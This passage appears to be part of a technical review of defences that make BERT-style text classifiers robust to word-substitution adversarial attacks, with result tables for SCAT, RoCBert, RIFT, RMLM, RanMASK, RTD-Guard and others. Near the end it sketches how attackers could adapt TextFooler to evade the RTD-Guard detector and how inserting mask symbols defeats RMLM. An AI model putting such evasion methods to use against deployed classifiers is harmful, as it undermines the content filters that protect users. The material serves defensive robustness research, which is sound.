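*SCAT* (Wu and Yeung, 2023) compared random words with synonyms as replacements in contrastive training. One version replaced words in each text with random ones from the training vocabulary, much as BERT's pretraining does, but far more often. Another used synonyms from a dictionary built the same way as TextFooler's. The full method, also called SCAT, starts from the random replacements, then finds the words that most influence the contrastive loss and replaces 30% of the text with BERT's suggestions.

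After this training, Wu and Yeung froze the network and trained only a small output layer on labelled news items. The figures below are for AG News, from one training run of each version. They used a version of BERT-Attack that removes antonyms.

| Contrastive training | Parameters trained on labels | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BERT) | All | 95.3% | 16.6% | 41.7% |
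| Random words | Output layer | 92.4% | 37.2% | 50.3% |
| Synonyms | Output layer | 89.4% | 63.4% | 30.2% |
| SCAT | Output layer | 91.7% | 43.8% | 57.9% |
| SCAT | All | 95.4% | 21.5% | 33.7% |

Training on synonyms gave by far the best result against TextFooler but left the model less accurate than ordinary BERT under BERT-Attack. Wu and Yeung suspect the model had overfitted to the synonym dictionary, learning to treat particular pairs of words as equivalent without learning to handle changed words in general.

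A network that started from random parameters instead of BERT did even worse with synonyms, reaching only 34.0% accuracy on unaltered news with four possible topics. Wu and Yeung suggest that the altered copies were so similar to the originals that the network could match them without learning much about language.

Random words gave smaller but more consistent gains. These gains may not support the denoising argument, because SCAT's training differs from BERT's in its loss as well as in how much of the text it corrupts. BERT is trained to predict the original word, whereas SCAT's networks are trained to keep the vector of the whole text stable. The same kind of noise may be much more useful with SCAT's loss.

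Part of the gain could also come from freezing the network. Wu and Yeung didn't test ordinary BERT with its parameters frozen and only the output layer trained, so the first row isn't a fair baseline for the three below it. Comparing random words with SCAT is fairer, since both used a frozen network. Averaged over three runs, SCAT raised accuracy under TextFooler from 38.1% to 45.1% on AG News and from 32.5% to 48.3% on DBpedia.

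The last row shows the results when Wu and Yeung fine-tuned the whole SCAT network, as developers normally do with BERT. Clean accuracy recovered, but most of the advantage on AG News disappeared, and under BERT-Attack the model was eight points worse than ordinary BERT. Fine-tuning didn't remove the benefit on DBpedia, where the model stayed about 17 points ahead of ordinary BERT under both attacks.

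### Chinese characters

In Chinese, a writer can disguise a word by using a character that sounds or looks the same, or by spelling the word in Latin letters according to its pronunciation. In *RoCBert*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) pretrained a Chinese model on text altered in nine ways, including these disguises, synonyms and swapped characters. They changed about 15% of the characters in each text, choosing informative words more often, and sometimes altered the same character in several ways. The loss combined contrastive learning with ordinary masked-word prediction, and the model also received information about each character's sound and appearance.

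On a sentiment task, RoCBert's accuracy was 91.5% on unaltered text and 83.1% under a Chinese version of TextFooler. The best of five other Chinese models fell to 65.7%. On four other tasks, RoCBert's lead under TextFooler ranged from one to seven points. These models differ in their training text and design, so Su and colleagues also trained smaller versions of RoCBert that differed in one respect at a time. Here are their accuracies on classifying news headlines:

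| Version | No attack | TextFooler | Argot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-word loss only | 54.6% | 38.6% | 33.8% |
| Contrastive loss only | 55.0% | 41.8% | 39.3% |
| Both losses | 55.4% | 47.7% | 44.6% |
| Both losses, Latin text split into common pieces | 55.4% | 38.2% | 35.7% |

Argot is an attack designed for Chinese. The first and third rows have almost the same accuracy without an attack, but adding the contrastive loss raised accuracy under TextFooler by nine points. This is good evidence that a model trained with masked-word prediction can be made much more robust. Masked-word prediction still helped, since both losses together did better than the contrastive loss alone.

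The last row supports Sun and colleagues' explanation of BERT's trouble with misspellings. The best version of RoCBert processed pronunciations and other Latin text one character at a time. Splitting that text into common pieces instead, as BERT does with English, cancelled the whole gain from the contrastive loss under the TextFooler attack.

RoCBert's pretraining did not use the search methods of TextFooler and Argot, but it included the kinds of changes they make. A better test of unfamiliar attacks comes from abusive messages and junk advertisements that real users had disguised to get past a filter. On a test set of about 400 messages, some disguised and some ordinary, RoCBert classified 87.1% correctly, compared with 85.9% for the best of the other models. That difference is only five messages and could easily be chance. Su and colleagues had also fine-tuned all the models on similar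 disguised messages, which probably narrowed the gap.

### Cleaning up BERT's vectors

*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) leaves BERT unchanged and adds a small denoising network on top. Each sentence is represented by a vector of 768 numbers, the average of BERT's contextual representations of its tokens, which the added network compresses to 128 numbers. The network learns from pairs of original and altered sentences, with a contrastive loss and a loss for reconstructing the original sentence's BERT vector from the altered sentence's vector. The alterations are random synonyms, deletions and mask symbols, applied to 70% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

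Heydari and colleagues altered 3,000 new sentences and tested whether each altered version was still closest to its own original. When they tried to replace 90% of the content words with synonyms, CDAE found the right original 91% of the time, compared with about 84% for SimCSE, an existing sentence model, and 46% for plain BERT. CDAE's advantage was larger for deletions and masks.

When Heydari and colleagues replaced up to about 30% of content words with synonyms, however, all the models matched the altered text to the right original nearly every time. Plain BERT is therefore very stable under random synonym substitution at rates not far from TextFooler's, yet TextFooler changes most of its predictions. A text's vector can stay close to the original by this measure and still cross the classifier's boundary between "positive" and "negative". Heydari and colleagues didn't test CDAE as a classifier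 or under attack, so its better stability may not make it any harder to fool.

Similar work on images uses masked image modelling, which hides patches of a picture and trains a network to fill them in. In *Beyond Pretrained Features* (2023), Zunzhi You and colleagues found that classifiers built this way are still easy to fool with small, chosen changes to the pixels. They got better protection from a variant that trains the network to remove random noise from pictures. They kept the part of the network that reconstructs pictures and used it to clean each image before classifying it. This approach may suit pictures better than text, because small pixel changes resemble the noise the network learned to remove, while a substituted word such as "lengthy" looks like any other word.

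## Does the classifier keep the ability to restore words, and does it help to use it separately?

On the evidence so far, the denoising argument and its critics could both be partly right. Pretraining may well teach BERT to restore words, but the finished classifier may make little use of that ability. Developers remove the word-predicting layer before fine-tuning, and the new loss rewards only correct labels, not spotting words that look wrong. If this is why BERT fails, two methods that researchers have tried should help. One makes the classifier keep more of what it learned in pretraining, and the other uses a separate model to repair the text before classification.

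### How far fine-tuning moves the network

Neural networks often get worse at an old task when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that this forgetting makes BERT classifiers easier to fool. They expect forgetting to be worst in adversarial training, because the altered texts are unlike the pretraining data and the training takes longer. As evidence, they measured how far fine-tuning on IMDB reviews moved the network's parameters from their pretrained values. The distance kept growing during adversarial training, and it was larger when the training gave more weight to robustness.

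Those measurements don't show that the network had lost the ability to restore words. Dong and colleagues call parameter distance an imperfect proxy for what a network computes. Amador Díaz López came closer to a direct test by putting RoBERTa's original word-predicting layer back on a fine-tuned model, which failed at first but recovered with further training. The distances also fit badly with the idea that pretrained parameters protect a classifier, since the networks trained to be more robust had moved further from those parameters.

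Dong and colleagues' remedy, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network and refers to it throughout fine-tuning. Let $S$ be the vector that the network being trained computes for a text, $T$ the frozen copy's vector for the same text, and $Y$ the label. Ordinary fine-tuning tries to make $S$ informative about $Y$. RIFT tries to maximise

$$I(S;Y) + I(S;T \mid Y)$$

where the second term is the information that $S$ carries about $T$ beyond what the label already gives. In practice, the procedure searches for an altered text $\hat{x}$ whose predicted probabilities $q$ differ most from those for the original $x$, and then minimises

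$$-\log q(y \mid x) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$$

The middle term measures how far apart the two predictions are. The last term is a contrastive loss, which trains the new network to give an altered review a vector that can be matched to the frozen network's vector for the original, from among those for other reviews with the same label. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves plain adversarial training.

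The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy. The genetic attack uses the same kind of search as GAversary.

| Fine-tuning | IMDB, clean | IMDB, genetic | IMDB, PWWS | SNLI, clean | SNLI, genetic | SNLI, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 89.2 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial | 78.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial, with parameters held near their pretrained values | 76.6 | 73.9 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
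| RIFT | 78.3 | 77.2 | 70.1 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 74.3 |

Under the genetic attack on IMDB, adversarial training accounts for 36.7 points of the 39.1-point gain, and keeping the pretrained features adds the other 2.4. Holding the parameters themselves near their old values didn't help. (The paper also gives 74.6% as the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training on IMDB, but that would be below its accuracy under attack.)

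Both kinds of adversarial training reduce accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews. An ordinary BERT classifier gets 7% of them wrong, while RIFT gets 22% wrong. The attacks take their substitutes from the same fixed lists as the training, which makes the defence look stronger than it would against an attacker with a different list.

The extra 2.4 points are weak evidence about word restoration, because $S$ and $T$ are vectors for the special token at the start of the text, and masked-word prediction doesn't train those vectors directly. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, RIFT's gain over adversarial training is slightly larger for RoBERTa, at 3.2 points. A better test of the forgetting claim would be to add the last term to ordinary fine-tuning, without any altered texts, and then attack the resulting classifier. Dong and colleagues tried this combination but report only that it raised RoBERTa's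 clean accuracy on IMDB by about 0.3 points.

### Repairing the text before classifying it

The other approach leaves the classifier unchanged and uses an intact masked language model to correct the text. Sun and Jiang (2019), in *Contextual Text Denoising with Masked Language Models*, did this for misspellings. Their procedure works from left to right, replacing each word with between one and four mask symbols, since the correct word may have more pieces than the misspelt one. It also appends the uncorrected text, so that the misspelling is still part of BERT's input. BERT then proposes about 3,000 candidates, and the procedure picks the one whose spelling is closest to the word that was masked.

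In "there is a fat dack swimming in the leake", this procedure gave "duck" and "lake", while a commercial spell-checker gave "sack" and "leak". On SNLI, random changes to letters lowered the accuracy of an LSTM-based classifier from 84.0% to 75.0%. The procedure raised it to 81.0%, while the spell-checker lowered it to 63.0%. Misspellings collected from real documents were harder to repair, and the procedure raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.0%. On clean text, it lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

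The same rule would do almost nothing against a synonym attack. If an attacker has changed "tedious" to "lengthy", BERT's 3,000 candidates will probably include "lengthy", and the rule would then choose it because its spelling matches exactly.

*Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (McDermott, Yang and Mao, 2023) introduces Mask-Defense, a method for repairing word substitutions. It masks each word in turn and records the probability BERT assigns to the masked word. Starting with the least probable, it replaces up to three words with BERT's predictions. Each replacement must be close to the word it replaces in a set of word vectors designed for synonyms, which keeps out the antonyms that BERT often predicts.

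In one news item, TextFooler changed "manager Brian Kerr" to "governance Daren Kerr" and "the 3-0 win" to "the 3-0 getting", among other changes, and BERT then classified the item as world news instead of sports. Mask-Defense restored "manager", replaced "getting" with "victory" and corrected a verb. It did not correct "Daren", but BERT classified the item as sports again.

McDermott and colleagues collected 1,000 successful attacks of each kind and counted how many the repair reversed.

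| | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler attacks reversed | 79.0% | 75.6% |
| PWWS attacks reversed | 68.8% | 65.7% |
| Correct predictions on clean texts that stayed correct | 98.2% | 98.7% |

TextFooler fooled BERT on 74.6% of all AG News items and failed on 19.8%, so these rates imply an accuracy of roughly 78% after repair. That is far higher than most results for undefended classifiers, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

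But the attacks were aimed at BERT without the repair. An attack like TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so most altered texts end up barely across the classifier's boundary, where almost any further change might push them back. McDermott and colleagues' analysis supports this. On AG News, the classifier's average loss was 1.28 on the TextFooler texts that the repair fixed and 2.24 on those it didn't. In Hauser and colleagues' experiments, random substitutions also reversed most attacks on a specially trained classifier, without any model to restore words. McDermott and colleagues didn't compare their repair with random replacements, so we can't tell from their results how much of its success depends on BERT's predictions.

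*RMLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes that comparison possible. Its system first damages the incoming text. It selects a quarter of the tokens, then replaces half of these with synonyms and most of the rest with mask symbols, "unknown" symbols or random tokens. A BERT model with extra training on this kind of damage then restores the text, sampling words according to their predicted probabilities, and a second BERT classifies the result. The two models train together, so the classifier learns from many restored versions of each training text. The system restores each incoming text twice and can flag it as an attack if the two versions get different labels.

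The attacks in the next table query the defended system itself and can change any number of words, unlike the attacks on Mask-Defense. The figures are for IMDB.

| Version | Clean accuracy | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT classifier | 92.6% | 6.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| With random damage only | 91.8% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| With restoration only | 89.0% | 15.8% | 36.9% | 2.9% |
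| With damage and restoration | 88.7% | 16.3% | 39.7% | 2.9% |
| Jointly trained classifier by itself | 92.6% | 38.3% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Full system without flagging | 92.4% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 17.7% |
| Full system | 92.3% | 47.6% | 54.7% | 32.5% |

Restoring the damaged text makes an ordinary classifier more accurate under TextFooler but less accurate under PWWS and BERT-Attack. The jointly trained classifier does well without restoration when it is in use, and under BERT-Attack it slightly beats the full system. Much of RMLM's benefit therefore comes from the better training data that restoration helps produce, which gives some support to the intermediate view. Restoration is not an especially good defense when applied to the classifier's input during use.

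When the system practiced on BERT's usual masking instead of the synonym-based damage, its accuracy fell from 32.5% to 15.5% under BERT-Attack and from 47.6% to 29.7% under PWWS. RMLM is less attractive for short texts because it lowers clean accuracy on SST-2 from 91.0% to 87.9%, compared with drops of about 0.3 points on IMDB and AG News.

### A guarantee from masked copies

None of these results rules out a stronger attack. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used masking to get a guarantee of robustness. Their method, RanMASK, makes many copies of a text and randomly masks most of the words in each. A classifier trained on texts masked at the same rate labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the prediction. No model fills in the hidden words, but Zeng and colleagues chose BERT and RoBERTa because they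 expected these models to infer something about them.

Suppose the text has $n$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and an attacker has changed $d$. A copy that hides all $d$ changed words is the same whether it comes from the original text $x$ or the altered text $x'$, so it gets the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed word can vote differently. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the visible words, and $\binom{n-d}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word, so the chance that a copy shows a changed word is

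$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-d}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Let $p(x)$ be the share of all possible copies of $x$ that get the correct label, and $\beta$ the share among only those copies that show one of the positions the attacker changes. In the worst case, the attack turns every correct vote in this group into a wrong one. The correct label loses at most $\beta\Delta$ of the vote:

$$p(x') \ge p(x) - \beta\Delta$$

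If the right-hand side is above one half, the correct label still has a majority, whatever the attacker wrote in those $d$ places. The proof doesn't assume the substitutes are synonyms, so it also covers misspellings and nonsense words. Earlier certified defences, including *SAFER*, required the defender to know the attacker's list of substitutes.

For a text of 40 words with four visible and two changed,

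$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{38}{4}}{\binom{40}{4}} = 1 - \frac{73{,}815}{91{,}390} \approx 0.19$$

The safest assumption about $\beta$ is that it equals 1, meaning that every copy in the affected group had voted correctly. The correct label then needs more than 69.2% of the vote on the original text. Zeng and colleagues instead found that $\beta$ is close to $p(x)$ and used that value, which reduces the requirement to 61.9%. Both thresholds rise quickly as the attacker changes more words:

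| Words changed, out of 40 | Chance that a copy shows one | Vote needed, $\beta = 1$ | Vote needed, $\beta = p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 0.55 | impossible | impossible |

The last column doesn't give a strict guarantee. Zeng and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by averaging over randomly chosen positions, but an attacker prefers the words that most support the correct label. Copies that show those words are more likely than average to get the right label, so the true $\beta$ for such an attack can be higher than $p(x)$. Using $\beta = 1$ avoids this problem but certifies fewer texts. There are also too many copies to check them all, so the method estimates the vote from a sample of 5,000 and uses a lower limit that holds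 with 95% confidence.

Under the formula, a certificate is possible only if the copies hide more than half of the words. With BERT's usual 15% masking, a single changed word would be visible in 85% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote could not guarantee the result.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in the journal version under the same title, report that RanMASK with RoBERTa certifies more than half of AG News items against any change to five words, and more than half of SST-2 sentences against any change to two. These counts are probably one too high. They also report a certificate for one changed word on AG News at a masking rate of 40%, but the changed word would appear in 60% of copies, and the formula allows no certificate in that case. The printed procedure adds one to $d$ each time a text passes the test and reports $d$ when it fails, so it gives the first number of changes it could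 not certify. The corrected results would be four words for AG News and one for SST-2.

Either way, the guarantee covers too few word changes to protect against a typical attack. TextFooler changed about nine words in an average news item. Masking more words extends the guarantee to more changes but leaves less text to classify. On AG News, clean accuracy falls from 96.2% with 40% of words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. On SST-2, it falls from 92.4% with 30% masked to 81.4% with 80% masked, and with 90% masked the classifier is no better than guessing.

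Results are worse on film reviews because one word can determine the whole opinion. If the copies hide more than half of the words, most copies of "Perfect performance by the actor" will lack "Perfect", and the vote becomes unreliable. No method should certify this line against every one-word change, because changing "Perfect" to "Terrible" should change the label. The certificate suits tasks like classifying news by topic, where several words indicate the same label. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank texts.

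### How voting can mislead an attacker

RanMASK also improves accuracy under ordinary attacks, even when they change more words than the few it can certify. Here are the results for BERT on AG News under TextFooler. The system either counts one vote per copy or adds up the classifier's raw scores.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 93.0% | 5.6% |
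| RanMASK, 90% masked, votes | 90.3% | 51.9% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked, scores | 91.3% | 47.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked, votes | 93.9% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked, scores | 94.4% | 13.2% |

Masking only 5% of the words seems to work best when the system counts votes, though the theorem gives no guarantee at that rate. This apparent strength almost disappears when the same classifier adds up scores instead. With so few words masked, nearly all the copies agree, so changing one word rarely changes any votes, and TextFooler's search has nothing to guide it. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend using scores to evaluate a defence. Temperature scaling, the best defence in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, may look strong for a similar reason.

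With 90% masked, the difference between votes and scores is under five points, so most of that gain doesn't depend on voting. But random masking may hide information from an attacker in other ways. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a classifier with random masking was hardest to fool when it used a single masked copy, and became easier to fool as it averaged over more. A single copy gives an attacker noisy feedback, and averaging removes the noise. The paper concludes that the robustness came largely from obscuring the attack.

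Different attacks also give very different results. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK on AG News with an attack called MAYA, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 19.8%.

### Filling the gaps before the vote

One extension is to restore the hidden words in each copy before classifying it. The theorem still applies because the guesses depend only on the visible words. Restoring the words can extend the guarantee, but only if the classifier then labels more of the copies correctly.

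In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) prompted the same model to fill in each masked copy and then classify the result. The model was Alpaca, a general-purpose language model from 2023 that had not been trained on either task. When more than 60% of the words are masked, the procedure deletes the masks instead of filling them, because the guesses would change the meaning too much.

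| Version | SST-2, clean | SST-2, DeepWordBug | SST-2, TextBugger | AG News, clean | AG News, DeepWordBug | AG News, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| Masked copies | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| Masked copies, gaps filled | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

Masking alone lowered Alpaca's clean accuracy and barely helped under attack. Filling in the masked words recovered most or all of the lost accuracy and raised accuracy under attack by 7.5 to 13 points. Both attacks rely mainly on altered characters, so the results are weaker evidence about synonyms. The attacks did query the complete system, including the masking and filling.

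Alpaca is a causal model, but it could fill gaps well enough to help, so restoration as a separate step doesn't require a model pretrained with masks.

Filling in masked words seems to help only when the classifier handles masked text badly. *MaskPure* (2024) also masks a text and fills in the gaps, and compares its certificates with those of RanMASK, whose classifier was trained to classify masked text directly. On AG News with 70% of words masked, RanMASK had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and MaskPure 93.1%, and both certified the same number of words. With 60% masked, the accuracies were 95.7% and 94.0%. The RanMASK figures come from the earlier study, so other details may differ, but there is no sign that filling in the missing words helps a classifier already trained on masked text.

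### A pretrained model as a detector

A defender can identify which input words look like replacements instead of predicting which word belongs in a gap. ELECTRA was pretrained to do this through replaced token detection, with a small masked language model supplying the replacements.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used the larger ELECTRA for this purpose without any further training. Their detector works in four steps:

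1. ELECTRA gives each token in the text a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector replaces the five most suspicious tokens with mask symbols.
3. The classifier under protection reads both versions, and the detector compares how confident it is in its original answer each time.
4. If the confidence has changed by more than about 0.3, the detector reports an attack.

In one example, a news item about an email scam mentions a police force's "fraud squad chief". An attack changed this to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT then classified the item as world news instead of science and technology, with a confidence of 0.54. ELECTRA marked most of the substituted phrase, and once it was masked, BERT chose the original category with a confidence of 0.96.

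Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on attacks against BERT. The table shows the percentage of attacks it caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of unaltered texts. GradMask, an older detector, works similarly but uses the classifier's gradients to choose which words to mask.

| Attack | RTD-Guard: AG News | IMDB | Yelp | GradMask: AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
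| TextFooler | 97.5 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 95.4 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| PWWS | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 94.8 |
| BAE | 98.1 | 98.0 | 98.9 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| TFAdjusted | 100 | 96.3 | 100 | 99.0 | 96.2 | 100 |

This is the best support for the intermediate view. As ordinary classifiers, ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, which share this kind of pretraining, did little better than BERT on TextFooler's texts. But ELECTRA helps catch nearly all such attacks when it is used separately and left unchanged. The probes of diffusion models also support this view, since they detected misspellings that the models did not seem to discount when answering.

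ELECTRA's skill only partly explains these scores. GradMask catches over 90% of the attacks without any model trained to spot replacements, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the altered texts being fragile. They are so close to the decision boundary that masking a few important words changes the prediction. Masking five random words would have given a useful baseline, but the study didn't test this.

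ELECTRA's advantage is clearer on unaltered texts. GradMask masks the words that matter most to the prediction, which in an unaltered review are the words that express the opinion. GradMask's false alarms increase sharply as it masks more words. ELECTRA tends to flag names and rare words, which a classifier usually doesn't need. With ELECTRA, masking more words left the detector's performance about the same or improved it.

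Other variations made little difference. Zhu and colleagues tried deleting the suspicious tokens, replacing them with an "unknown" symbol, and having a masked language model fill the gaps. The table gives AUROC on AG News as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

| Treatment of suspicious tokens | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Replaced with "unknown" | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 96.3 |
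| Deleted | 97.6 | 97.4 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Refilled by a language model | 98.0 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 97.2 |

Restoring a likely word was no better than leaving the gap, so finding the suspicious words matters more than replacing them well. An ELECTRA model with 14 million parameters did nearly as well as the one with 335 million, scoring 97.7 for TextFooler and 95.2 for BAE.

A detector of this kind also takes little compute. It needs one pass through ELECTRA and two through the classifier, and took 35 seconds for 2,444 news items, compared with nine for the classifier alone. But a false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for most services. If one text in a hundred were an attack, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct. The detector also needs a model trained in the language of the text, and ELECTRA learned to judge replacements in English.

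### Attackers who know about the defence

The main objection to these methods is that an attacker with access to the system, including its repair step, can search for words that survive the repair. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), which concerns images, attackers who knew the defence removed most of the protection that simple image transformations had seemed to give.

It matters whether an attack merely queries the defended system or also exploits knowledge of how the defence works:

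| Defence | Attack queried the defended system | Study included an attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| RIFT | Yes | No |
| Mask-Defense | No | No |
| RMLM | Yes | Yes |
| RanMASK | Yes | No, but it removed the effect of voting |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Yes | No |
| RTD-Guard | No | No |

This objection applies least to RIFT, which changes only the classifier's parameters and adds no separate step for an attacker to exploit. The results for Mask-Defense and RTD-Guard are the least reliable, because the attacker in both studies was trying to fool an undefended classifier.

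Wang and colleagues did try to break their own system. They extended PWWS so that it could also insert special symbols, including mask symbols, which the restoring model would turn into new words. The full system's flagging was at its most sensitive setting. BERT's accuracy fell further on all three datasets:

| | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 50.4% | 76.3% | 44.1% |
| PWWS with inserted symbols | 33.4% | 46.4% | 18.7% |

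This attack changed far more of each text, 84% of the words on IMDB compared with 45% for ordinary PWWS, so many of the altered reviews probably no longer read like the originals. A service could also remove the special symbols before processing a text. The experiment shows that attackers can target the restoring model, but it doesn't show how well RMLM would work against an informed attacker limited to good synonyms.

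In their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found no published attack designed for MaskPure or for DiffuseDef, a defence that removes noise from a classifier's internal vectors. They consider the robustness of both unaudited.

An attack on RTD-Guard would not be hard to design. TextFooler already rejects candidates that fail a similarity test, and an attacker could add a test that rejects any word ELECTRA flags as a likely replacement. The attacker could also keep replacing words after the label changes, until the classifier is so confident in the wrong label that masking five tokens has little effect. These changes would leave fewer usable substitutes and require altering more words, so the detector might still make attacks harder. Only RanMASK's certificate, among the results here, already covers such an attacker, because its proof allows for any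 replacement words. With a strict value of $\beta$, however, it covers only a few changed words per text.
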